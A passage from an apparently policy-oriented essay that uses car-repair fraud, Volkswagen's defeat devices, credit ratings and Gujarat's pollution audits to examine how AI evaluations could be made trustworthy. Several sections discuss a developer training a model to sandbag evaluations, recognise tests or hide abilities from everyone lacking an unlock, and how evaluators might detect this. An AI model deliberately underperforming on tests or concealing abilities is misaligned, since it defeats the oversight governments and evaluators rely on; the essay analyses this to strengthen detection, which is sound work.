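Another possible explanation is that garages treat customers out of habit. Schneider varied what a single customer said at the counter, which a mechanic might disbelieve or ignore. A garage beside a motorway serves passing strangers every day, and its staff may have come to treat every customer as one. If so, an evaluator would learn more from finding out what sort of business a developer has been running for years than from offering it a long relationship. But this is only a guess, because motorway garages may differ from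 others in ways unrelated to reputation.

### Price competition and second opinions

Rasch and Waibel's finding on competition also seems to conflict with laboratory evidence. In *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*, Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2013) used the same game as Dulleck and Kerschbamer, without liability or verifiability, and always let customers recognise and choose their sellers. Sellers set their own prices in half of the groups, while the researchers fixed prices at 4 and 8 for the first nine rounds in the other half. During those rounds, sellers undertreated about 61% of customers with a major problem when they competed on price, compared with 28% when prices were fixed.

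Customers were less willing to punish cheating sellers when prices could fall. Sellers asked an average of 7.30 for the expensive treatment before they first undertreated someone and 6.04 afterwards, and the lower price brought customers back. When prices were fixed, cheating sellers could not offer a discount, and customers returned less often. This fits Klein and Leffler's argument that sellers stay honest only if being trusted is profitable.

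Mimra and colleagues also let some customers see how every seller had treated all previous customers. This had no significant effect on undertreatment. With prices fixed at 4 and 8, it appeared to reduce overcharging from 71% to 41%, but the difference disappeared when the researchers fixed the prices one point lower. Under price competition, overcharging was if anything more common when customers could see these histories. Sharing information about sellers therefore seems to help only when honest work pays well enough.

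In the groups with fixed prices, sellers also began to exploit their reputations one round before those reputations lost their value. Everyone knew from the start that after the ninth round the researchers would cut the price of the expensive treatment to 3, half of what it cost to provide. Undertreatment averaged 23% over the first eight rounds and 28% over the first nine, which implies a rate of very roughly 65% in the ninth round alone.

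Competition probably had the opposite effect in the German study because it made a second opinion easier to get. Rasch and Waibel reason that mechanics are more careful when a driver can have a suspicious diagnosis checked at one of many nearby garages. The laboratory customers could switch sellers between rounds, but they couldn't get a second diagnosis of the same problem. Competition can even reward dishonesty when the customer wants a false result, as with exhaust inspections in California. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* reports that drivers there are 30% more likely to return to a station that passed them than to one that failed them.

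Second opinions reduce needless treatment in some laboratory experiments that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review. They work because the second expert can examine the same car or patient afresh. A second evaluator doesn't have this advantage if the developer has already tampered with the model.

Having different people diagnose and treat has a similar weakness, and the results are mixed even when nobody tampers with the evidence. In one medical experiment from the same review, this separation reduced overtreatment by 26% but increased undertreatment by 19%, and the overall gain in efficiency was small and not significant. The diagnosing doctor no longer profited from recommending too much treatment, but also lost the incentive to recommend enough. Outside testing takes the grading out of an AI developer's control, but the evaluator still needs a reason to look hard for dangerous abilities.

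### When reputation helps

Balafoutas and Kerschbamer conclude that research shows no systematic effect of reputation on fraud in these markets, and that the effect of competition is at best ambiguous. They also describe an experiment by Grosskopf and Sarin that tested for a perverse effect predicted by Ely and Välimäki, in which an honest mechanic avoids the right repair in order to look honest. Grosskopf and Sarin found hardly any sign of this effect, which makes it somewhat less likely that evaluators' suspicion would deter developers from useful safety work. However, the benefits of reputation were also generally smaller than theory predicted.

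Online reviews offer more encouraging evidence. In *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023) sent undercover customers with identical laptops that wouldn't start to 58 computer repair shops in Berlin. The only fault was slightly loose memory modules, which a technician could fix by pushing them back in. Shops with below-median ratings charged €59.52 on average and better-rated shops charged €43.48, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

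An earlier part of the study, in five other cities, suggests that the worse-rated shops were less honest, not just more expensive. Some customers there told the shop a wrong guess about the fault, which any competent technician would have immediately recognized as wrong. This raised the average price from about €38 to €67, excluding one bill for €450. Other customers named a high price limit, which had a similar effect. In both cases, the shops with many bad reviews took the most advantage.

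Customers could not tell whether a bill was fair, and their reviews dealt mostly with friendliness and whether the computer worked again. Shops praised for these qualities also tended to bill honestly, but only when the praise came from reviews that Yelp classed as reliable. Among the reviews Yelp did not recommend, shops with more praise charged higher prices, perhaps because shops had written or bought some of those reviews.

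The Berlin reviews helped customers find the shops that were already honest, but the result doesn't mean that they made any shop more honest. An evaluator could similarly judge a developer by its conduct where outsiders can check it, such as whether it reports its own mistakes. This would be a weaker guide than the Berlin ratings, because there are only a few leading developers, and any that planned to cheat on evaluations would have good reason to behave well wherever outsiders could check.

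### Whether anyone ever finds out

Reputation has worked much better in experiments with experience goods, whose quality buyers discover by using them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer compare their results with those of Huck, Lünser and Tyran, who found large effects of reputation in a simpler version of the same game. In that version, every customer needed the high quality and therefore always noticed cheating. Dulleck and Kerschbamer explain the difference by arguing that a good reputation is worth more when cheating is always detected.

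Detecting fraud does not by itself protect customers. Undertreated customers in the 2011 experiment knew at once that their problem was unsolved, and reputation alone still didn't protect them. Reputation began to help in the groups with fixed prices, where customers could leave a cheating seller for another and the cheating seller had a decent income to lose. But reputation can help only if customers first discover the fraud, and that step is the most likely to fail when a developer makes a model underperform on an evaluation.

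Much of the evidence of fraud in car repair exists only because researchers knew the condition of the car before the mechanic saw it. Schneider could count the garages that missed the low coolant because he had drained it himself. Nobody can test an AI developer in the same way, since the developer builds the model and outsiders have no independent record of what it can do. Evaluators also can't learn from one another, as the Berlin customers did, if they have all seen the same false score.

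People might still discover a false score if they saw the model do something in ordinary use that it had failed to do in the test, or if an employee revealed how the company had trained it.

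## Volkswagen: a product built to behave differently under test

Volkswagen's emissions fraud, exposed by measurements on ordinary roads, is the closest industrial parallel to training a model to give misleading test results. For model years 2009 to 2016, the company sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests, ran the full pollution controls during them, and cut the controls back in normal driving. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017). Worldwide, about 11 million vehicles reportedly had the software.

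### What regulators and buyers could see

A carmaker can't sell a car in the United States without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and it must apply again for each model year. According to the statement of facts in Volkswagen's plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, the company supplied results from a published test procedure and had to describe and justify every device that altered the emission controls. It also signed a statement that, to the best of its "information and belief", those controls would not cause an unreasonable risk to public health. Volkswagen left the cheating software out of its applications. The regulators had a written promise much like the one an AI developer might make about its training, but Volkswagen's promise was false.

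Manufacturers also had to test cars after they went on sale, and the EPA tested a few dozen in-use vehicles a year in its own laboratory. Yacobucci (2015) told the US Congress in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* that neither programme found a problem. European regulators relied more on government testing before sale, and they missed it too, since finding the problem depended less on who ran the test than on whether the software could recognise the test.

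Buyers could judge how the car drove and how much fuel it used, but they could not notice the extra NOx, which mostly harmed other people. The cheating even made some cars more pleasant to own. Audi's larger engines used less of the fluid that removes NOx from the exhaust, so the cars could have a smaller fluid tank, a bigger boot and longer intervals between services. If an AI developer avoided restrictions by hiding a model's dangerous ability, its customers would be in a similar position, because they would get a more capable model sooner and have nothing to complain about.

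### Nearly ten years of concealment

The deception lasted from about May 2006 to November 2015. According to the statement of facts, Volkswagen's managers had realised they couldn't design a diesel that would both meet the new American limit and attract enough customers. The problem was more commercial than technical, because a BMW diesel largely met the same limit on the road.

In November 2006, a supervisor listened to some engineers' objections, decided to go ahead, and in effect told those present not to get caught. In 2012, parts began to fail in some cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. Two more supervisors learned of the software as a result, and both told the engineers to destroy the document that explained it. Volkswagen then made the software better at recognising tests and installed the new version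 in customers' cars, telling customers and regulators that the update dealt with durability and emissions.

At least six supervisors took part in the cheating, and several engineers knew about it. This is discouraging for anyone who expects a company's staff to reveal a false evaluation result quickly. The engineers' objections reached people who had the authority to stop the cheating but chose to continue it.

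### From a road test to an admission

The investigation began with the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit that studies vehicle emissions. It had seen reports that some European diesels passed their official tests but polluted far more on the road, and it wanted to measure similar cars in the United States, where rules were stricter. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers, recalled that West Virginia University proposed a study with several options for about $194,000 and received about $69,000.

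That paid for tests of three cars. Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted each car with portable measuring equipment and drove it over five routes in California, on motorways, in cities and in the hills (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). Two of the cars, both Volkswagens, also went through the official test procedure at a laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator.

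| Car | NOx on the road, relative to the US limit | NOx in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times | about half the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 times | just over a third of the limit |
| C | at or below the limit, but about 10 times on the hilly route | not tested |

Comparing the road and laboratory results was more informative than either result alone. If the researchers had only driven the cars on the road, Volkswagen could have said that those particular cars were faulty, but the laboratory results showed that their pollution controls worked. The road tests also started with warm engines, which should have lowered emissions.

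But the contrast didn't prove fraud, because a difference between test and use can have causes other than cheating. Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars and suggested a technical reason for some of the excess in car A. Car C, which came from another manufacturer, exceeded the limit tenfold in the hills. The ICCT had also found other companies' diesels over the limit in real use, and Yacobucci noted in September 2015 that only Volkswagen had so far been accused of using such software.

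Volkswagen took advantage of this ambiguity. After learning of the study, Oliver Schmidt, who ran its environmental office in Michigan, wrote to a colleague, "It should first be decided whether we are honest," according to the criminal complaint quoted in Automotive Fleet. For more than 18 months the company gave regulators data and presentations that pointed to innocent technical faults, and offered a voluntary recall. The California regulator and the EPA tested cars themselves and asked increasingly specific questions. Volkswagen disclosed the software to them on September 3, 2015, and the EPA made the case public on September 18.

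Reputation did little to bring this about. The ICCT acted on measurements from Europe, the university produced new ones, and the regulators persisted because they had a discrepancy they could reproduce. They also had power over Volkswagen, which needed their certificate for every new model year. If anything, the company's good name may have given it more time, since people are more likely to believe a technical excuse from a respected engineering firm. Its reputation became important after the admission, when customers could react.

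Thiruvengadam also wrote that serendipity "played a major role". With such a small budget, testing a different three cars might have turned up nothing worth pursuing.

### Penalties that came too late to deter

In 2016, Volkswagen settled American claims over its 2.0-litre cars for $14.7 billion and its 3.0-litre cars for $1 billion. In January 2017, it agreed to pay a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion. It pleaded guilty to three felonies and accepted an outside monitor for at least three years. Prosecutors also charged six executives and employees. The Associated Press' *Volkswagen pleads guilty to evading U.S. pollution rules* put the total cost of the scandal at about $21 billion at the time of the plea.

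Earlier offenders had paid far less. In 1998 seven manufacturers of heavy diesel engines settled charges that their software let engines pass the EPA's 20-minute test and then disabled the controls on the highway, where NOx rose to as much as three times the limit. The U.S. Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998) called it the largest enforcement action in the history of the Clean Air Act. General Motors had settled a case over Cadillacs in 1995. Dividing each total by the number of vehicles or engines gives a rough comparison:

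| Case | Vehicles or engines | Total cost | Cost for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors, 1995 | 500,000 | $45 million | $90 |
| Diesel engine makers, 1998 | 1.3 million | just over $1 billion | about $770 |
| Volkswagen in the US, 2016–17 | 590,000 | $20 billion | about $34,000 |

Volkswagen's total includes buying back cars, while most of the 1998 total went to cleaner engines, recalls and research. The 1998 penalty itself was $83.4 million, or about $64 per engine.

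The 1998 case also did little to damage the engine makers' reputations. Transport Topics' *EPA Fines Engine Makers* reported that they continued to deny breaking the law. Together they supplied 95% of the American market, so a trucking company that wanted to punish them would have had trouble finding another supplier. The market for the most capable AI models is also concentrated, so customers might have few alternatives if several leading developers broke the promise.

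Volkswagen's management apparently expected similar treatment. According to *Key events*, in Volkswagen's 2015 annual report, the board members dealing with the matter thought the costs would resemble those of earlier cases and "appeared to be controllable". *Diesel Issue*, in the 2017 annual report, adds that an American law firm had advised that the authorities had resolved similar cases amicably. This account is self-serving, because it makes the eventual loss look unforeseeable, and it concerns 2015 rather than the decision in 2006. But the expectation was reasonable, since Volkswagen would have paid about $450 million at the 1998 cost per engine. It paid more than 40 times as much.

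A penalty that nobody foresees can deter only later cheating, and it may not deter much of that. Cummins, one of the companies that settled in 1998, later agreed to pay $1.675 billion to resolve new claims that its engines contained defeat devices, Local News Matters reported. The EPA had accused Volkswagen itself of using them as early as 1973. These cases show that a public history of sanctions was not enough to deter every company, but they can't show how many companies the fines did deter, because companies that stay honest don't appear in the record.

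The 1998 settlements did more to raise the chance of detection, because they led the engine makers to pay West Virginia University to evaluate and propose a mobile system for measuring emissions on the road. Carder, who led the team that exposed Volkswagen, had belonged to the group that developed the system, according to Transport Topics' *Volkswagen Scandal Harkens Back to Truck Engine Makers' 1998 Battle With EPA*. The settlements thus helped pay for the method that later exposed Volkswagen. In 2015, a week after announcing the Volkswagen case, the EPA warned manufacturers that it might require additional tests to look for similar software. The final settlement, in 2017, made Volkswagen test its own cars with portable equipment.

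### What the scandal cost other German carmakers

In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) studied how the scandal affected other German carmakers in the United States, such as BMW and Mercedes-Benz. They compared the change in those companies' sales after the scandal with the change at carmakers less likely to be hurt by it, a method known as difference-in-differences. They also estimated a demand model, which uses prices and sales to infer how much buyers value each car.

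They found that buyers valued the other German companies' cars at $2,057 less on average, and that this reduced those companies' annual sales by 34.6%. The percentage compares actual sales with what the companies would have sold without the scandal, not with the previous year's sales. Since $2,057 is only about 4% of the price of a $50,000 car, such a large loss of sales implies that many buyers switch readily between brands. The result assumes that nothing else affected German carmakers differently from other carmakers at the same time. Even if the true effect were half as large, it would be a heavy loss for companies that had no part in Volkswagen's fraud.

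Economists call this collective reputation, meaning people judge a company partly by the conduct of others they associate with it. BMW was in the group that lost sales, even though its diesel had done well in the road tests that exposed Volkswagen.

An honest AI developer faces the same risk. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, with a detection probability of 0.05, also faces a 5% chance in each period that a rival's scandal ends outsiders' trust in all developers. The honest developer's reputation is then worth about 69 instead of 100. Because it has less to lose by cheating, the largest gain from cheating that it would turn down falls from 4.5 to about 2.9.

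Because developers share a collective reputation, honest ones also have a reason to pay for checks on their rivals. A $69,000 road test cost a tiny fraction of what BMW and Mercedes-Benz lost from the scandal, and either company could have bought a Volkswagen and tested it years earlier. But a company that exposes a rival may be hurt by the scandal too, so it might prefer to keep quiet and hope nobody else looks. Developers could reduce this problem by jointly funding an independent evaluator before anyone suspects a particular company.

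In INSEAD Knowledge, Bachmann, Ehrlich and Fan advise firms that share a reputation to plan for the fallout if another member of the group misbehaves. An AI developer could sensibly prepare by keeping training records to show a sceptical government. Governments may be better than car buyers at telling one company from another, since they can ask for such evidence and have staff to examine it. But they could also respond to one company's fraud by tightening the rules for everyone.

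### What a road test would be for an AI model

Anyone could buy a Volkswagen, attach measuring equipment, drive it, and compare its NOx emissions with the legal limit in grams per mile. The car emitted NOx whether or not anyone measured it. The nearest equivalent to those emissions for an AI model is what happens when the public uses it.

This could work well if a developer had trained a model to fail only on tasks that look like tests. A security company might then find that a model with a low hacking score wrote working attacks during the company's authorised tests of clients' systems. Without waiting for such a discovery, evaluators could build tasks from real work and run them through ordinary customer accounts, so that neither the developer nor the model could easily recognise an evaluation.

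Comparing public use with test results would work less well if the model hid the ability from everyone except people who knew how to unlock it. Public use would then match the test results, and both would understate what the model can do. Knowledge of dangerous pathogens is difficult to check this way even without such a lock, because few customers ask about them, the model refuses most who do, and anyone who succeeded in misusing the answers would be unlikely to report it.

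Once a company publishes a model's weights, outsiders can examine the same files for years, and the company can't alter their copies. Outsiders can also train the model further to see whether a hidden ability emerges. If the model runs only on the company's own servers, the company can replace it at any time, much as Volkswagen updated the software in its customers' cars. It could also give evaluators a different version from the one it releases.

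Even if users clearly showed that a model had an ability it hadn't shown on evaluations, the developer could say they had found a better way to draw it out, and sometimes this would be true. Volkswagen held out for 18 months against measurements of a single pollutant, and an AI developer would have more innocent explanations to choose from.

The delay also weakens deterrence. About six years passed between Volkswagen's first model year with the software and its admission. At an annual discount factor of 0.9, a loss six years away counts for about 53% of its size. Including the earlier 30% chance each year that the AI race ends reduces this to about 6%.

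None of these checks covers a model that a company uses only internally. Such models could matter a great deal under an agreement to slow AI development, like the one Pachocki has proposed, because a company could exceed the agreed limit and use the model for its own research without releasing it. Only the company's staff and any outsiders it let in could notice that the model did better at work than in the test.

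## Inspectors paid by those they inspect: credit ratings, exhaust tests and factories in Gujarat

A developer that can't make its promise believable could pay a certifier to examine its records and vouch for it. Governments and rivals would then have to trust the certifier instead. Whether that is easier depends on what the certifier loses by giving a false report, who chooses the certifier and who pays it. Bond markets, vehicle inspection programmes and environmental regulators have all relied on inspectors paid by the companies or drivers they inspect. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists measured how often such inspectors lied.

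### What a certifier has to lose

A scandal can destroy a certifier's whole business, because nearly all its income depends on being believed. Only part of a developer's income does, much as a carmaker caught lying still has cars to sell. The certifier also has many clients, and a false report for one of them endangers the fees from all the others.

How far this goes depends on the numbers. Suppose each client pays a certifier 10 per period, which is worth 100 in present value at the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier. One client asks for a single false report and will leave for good if it doesn't get one. Refusing costs the certifier 100. Agreeing costs it all n of its clients from the next period on, if outsiders find out, which happens with probability p. Honesty pays if

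100 ≤ 0.9 × p × 100n

The certifier will refuse to give a one-off false report only if it has at least 23 clients of equal value when p is 0.05, or at least two when p is 0.65. If the client wanted a false report in every period, four clients would be enough even at 0.05, because the certifier would run the risk repeatedly. So a certifier is most tempted by a one-off favour, such as approving a single important release.

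Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so a certifier that worked only for them could not have 23 equally valuable clients. A large testing or accounting firm could, but this would help only if a scandal over one AI model also drove away its clients in other industries.

*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) reached a similar conclusion about credit rating agencies, which assess how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The agencies had argued that they could not risk their reputation by giving lax ratings. In the paper's model, that argument holds only if an agency earns enough of its income from something other than rating complex products. If most of its income comes from rating complex products, the agency will sometimes be too lax, and it may build a reputation by rating truthfully and then exploit it.

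VoxEU's *Do reputational concerns lead to reliable ratings?* points out that wanting to look reliable is also different from wanting to be reliable. An agency's analysts may privately doubt a bond that everyone else considers safe. If the agency gives it a low rating and the borrower repays, the agency looks incompetent, so it may prefer to go along with the general view. An AI evaluator that suspected a respected developer of sandbagging because of a few odd scores would face the same choice.

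### How much a certificate reveals

Even an honest certifier may choose to tell buyers very little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, studied a certifier that can discover a product's quality and decides in advance what to disclose. He found that, in a range of settings, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum.

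For example, suppose sellers have goods worth anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and only the sellers know what their goods are worth. If the certifier charges 50 to reveal a good's exact value, only sellers with goods worth more than 50 will pay, so it earns an average of 25 per seller. Now suppose it gives the same certificate to anyone who pays, and buyers assume that a good without a certificate is worthless. A certified good then sells for 50, the average value, so every seller will pay up to 50 for the certificate. The certifier can earn twice as much this way without telling buyers anything about what the goods are worth.

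Real buyers are seldom that suspicious of uncertified goods, but sellers too may prefer crude certificates. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, concluded that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide, and that a higher passing standard could make the market more efficient. A government that relied on a certificate about an AI model would therefore do better to specify what the certificate must contain than to let the developer and the certifier decide.

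Producers have more reason to bribe a certifier when its certificates are more informative. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) notes that nobody has a reason to bribe Lizzeri's certifier, because its certificate reveals almost nothing. But a certificate meant to make producers invest in quality has to distinguish good products from bad ones, which gives producers of bad ones a reason to bribe the certifier. Certification can still be worthwhile. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic certification and provision of quality*, found that a certifier leads sellers to offer better goods, though not as good as they would if buyers were fully informed.

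Lizzeri also showed that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. But in the model in *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009), two rating agencies serve investors worse than one, because the borrower can buy the more favourable rating and hide the other.

This can happen even if every certifier is honest. Suppose each certifier's test passes 20% of bad products, and certifiers make their mistakes independently. A seller that hires one certifier has a 20% chance of getting a bad product approved. If it hires two and publishes the better result, the chance rises to 36%, and with three, to about 49%.

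Bolton and colleagues also found that agencies inflate ratings more when more investors take them at face value, or when the agencies expect less damage to their reputations. They propose that borrowers pay before they learn the rating and that agencies be required to disclose every rating they produce. AI developers could adopt both rules without any new science by paying evaluators in advance and announcing each evaluation before it starts, so that outsiders would notice a missing result.

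### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies at first sold their ratings to investors. According to *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011), they switched to charging the issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, at about the time cheap photocopying spread in the early 1970s. Investors could by then easily pass a rating on to others who hadn't paid. An AI evaluation's result would be even easier to copy, so charging the governments and rivals that use it would be difficult unless they agreed to share the cost.

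Under the issuer-pays system, Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged companies up to 0.0425% of a bond's value for a rating in 2008, with a minimum of $67,500. At the top rate, the fee for a $500 million bond would be $212,500. A better rating lets the issuer borrow more cheaply, so the agency's customer wants a high rating more than an accurate one.

Some investors want high ratings too. Many pension funds and insurers may hold only bonds rated "investment grade", the safer part of the scale, and a downgrade can force them to sell. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes the complaint that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends". The same could happen with AI if a government wanted a new model released quickly and welcomed reports that it wasn't dangerous.

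#### The mortgage ratings

The system failed most visibly with securities built from thousands of American home loans. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A, its highest grade, in 2006. In June 2007, shortly before the mass downgrades began, a stock analyst reported S&P's claim that "reputation is more important than revenues".

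There is some evidence that commercial interests influenced credit ratings, though a wrong rating isn't necessarily dishonest, since many people misjudged American house prices. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies. Griffin and Tang studied two teams at one agency that judged the same kind of complex security. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by investors and the other by issuers. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

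The penalties came late. S&P agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the US government and a group of states, and Moody's agreed in 2017 to pay about $864 million. Becker and Milbourn report that Moody's revenue had grown from $457 million in 1997 to $2,259 million in 2007. Its settlement was about 38% of its 2007 revenue, or about 13% after applying a discount factor of 0.9 per year for the ten years in between.

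Both agencies also remained dominant. Regulations and investment contracts require ratings, and three agencies had more than 90% of the market in 2008, so investors and issuers had few alternatives. A certifier can keep most of its customers after losing much of its credibility if the law requires its approval.

The mortgage securities were also fairly new and complicated, so the agencies had less of a track record to protect in rating them than in rating ordinary company bonds. A certifier of AI models would be in this position repeatedly, because each generation of models would bring new abilities to test.

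#### A third agency

Regulators had long hoped that more competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this using the growth of Fitch, which had been much smaller than Moody's and S&P. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third in 2007, but its share grew much faster in some industries than in others. They compared Moody's and S&P's ratings across industries and years as Fitch's share changed.

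All three of their measures of quality got worse as Fitch grew:

- Ratings rose. A typical increase in Fitch's share (one standard deviation, or about 14 percentage points) went with a one-step upgrade for roughly one company in five, or one in nine after adjusting for differences between companies.
- Ratings became a poorer guide to the interest rates that investors demanded on the bonds.
- Ratings became worse at predicting default. When Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

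Becker and Milbourn favor the explanation that Klein and Leffler's theory suggests: competition reduced the future profits that made a good reputation worth protecting. Shopping for ratings is a less likely cause here, since Moody's and S&P rated almost every publicly issued American corporate bond whether or not the issuer paid. Fitch also doesn't seem to have expanded in industries where default was unusually hard to predict, since companies' accounts predicted default no worse where it expanded.

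This finding is disputed. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. Results from other markets are mixed. Becker and Milbourn mention a study in which S&P's arrival improved how insurance companies were rated, a market one agency had dominated. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after a fourth agency, DBRS, gained share. Pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings.

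A monopoly evaluator is therefore not necessarily best for AI, but the evidence gives little reason to hope that evaluators competing for developers' business will keep one another honest.

### Exhaust tests

Rating agencies can at least argue that investors would eventually stop believing inflated ratings. In vehicle emissions testing, the driver chooses the inspector and needs a certificate, but doesn't care whether the test is accurate. The people who breathe the exhaust have no say in the choice.

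California drivers tend to return to stations that passed them. Hubbard's 2002 study, *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, also found that stations with high failure rates attracted fewer customers overall. Drivers therefore chose stations by reputation, but they valued help in passing, so a station known for strictness would have lost business.

Competition made this worse in New York State. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 stations. Stations with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. The higher pass rates alone don't prove cheating, because these stations may have attracted cleaner cars, but the loss of customers makes leniency the more natural explanation.

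As described earlier, German garages overcharged less when they had more competitors, because their customers wanted an honest bill. Competition gives customers more of what they want. A certifier's reputation therefore protects the public only if the people who choose the certifier need the truth. An AI developer may want a careful evaluator, particularly if it worries about its own model, but a developer that was sandbagging would want one that rarely noticed.

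### Factories in Gujarat

Gujarat has tested what happens when companies no longer choose their own inspectors. In 1996 the state's High Court introduced a system in which factories with a high potential to pollute must hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

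The system had strong safeguards on paper. Auditors needed qualified staff and had to renew their certification every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban them for false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants said a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000. At such prices, many auditors presumably did not take all the measurements.

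Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 of the plants for a reformed system, and the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
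- Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system. This allowed the researchers to compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. The contrast was starkest for airborne particles, for which many auditors under the old system reported a figure just below the legal limit:

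| Readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particle limit, but the rechecks showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

The reform cut such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. It didn't end the cheating, because auditors still put too many readings just under the limit, as the table shows. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants in the reformed group, where their pay and their next job no longer depended on pleasing the plant. That makes it unlikely that the reform simply attracted more honest auditors.

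The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the average reduction came from a few extremely dirty plants. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

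The number of plants within the legal limits hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator used its powers. Honest reports changed a plant's behaviour when the plant expected the regulator to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 50% above the limit.

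The experiment tested the four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed, but there are some clues. Reported pollution jumped in the reformed group when bonuses for accuracy began, though something else might have changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently had a reading rechecked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, where they had not expected rechecks. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, since an unmonitored auditor could take the money without reporting more accurately.

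Rechecking was probably powerful because it made lying risky. If one visit in five is rechecked at random, an auditor who falsifies the results of ten visits has an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked. In the earlier calculations, this probability of detection mattered more than the size of any bond.

#### Honest auditors in a dishonest market

Some auditors under the old system were accurate even though plants had good reason to avoid them. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms that plants had hired under that system. Fifteen reported less pollution on average than the rechecks found, and for seven of these the gap was too large to plausibly be due to chance. But the firms ranged from unbiased to very inaccurate, and the head of the regulator said it knew which were which.

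Audit firms at the 75th percentile of accuracy seemed to charge 12% more than those at the 25th, though with so few firms this could be chance. Plants whose auditors were more accurate by the same margin also received about 22% fewer costly penalties. The researchers' best explanation is that cleaner plants paid extra for a trusted auditor in order to show the regulator that they had little to hide.

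An AI developer that had kept its promise might likewise choose a notoriously strict evaluator, and governments could reasonably give it some credit for doing so if they can tell strict evaluators from lenient ones. Gujarat's regulator could tell which auditors were strict, perhaps because it inspected about 80% of the plants itself each year. Even there, the market for strict auditors did not clean up the dirty plants, which kept hiring lenient ones.

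#### From experiment to policy

Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015, using software so that neither regulators nor auditors choose who audits whom. India followed with national Environment Audit Rules in August 2025. According to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, the rules provide for random selection but do not require anyone to publish the audit reports, and a government official's findings override an auditor's. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the system will also need pooled fees and repeat audits. At the end of December 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still choosing an agency to run the scheme.

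### What AI evaluators could copy

AI developers could set up the central fund themselves. Each would pay in according to its size, and an administrator would choose the evaluators and pay them a fixed fee whatever they found. Mathis and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for credit ratings, called the platform-pays model. Evaluators would then gain nothing by being known as lenient, and developers could not pick whichever evaluator seemed most likely to give them favourable results.

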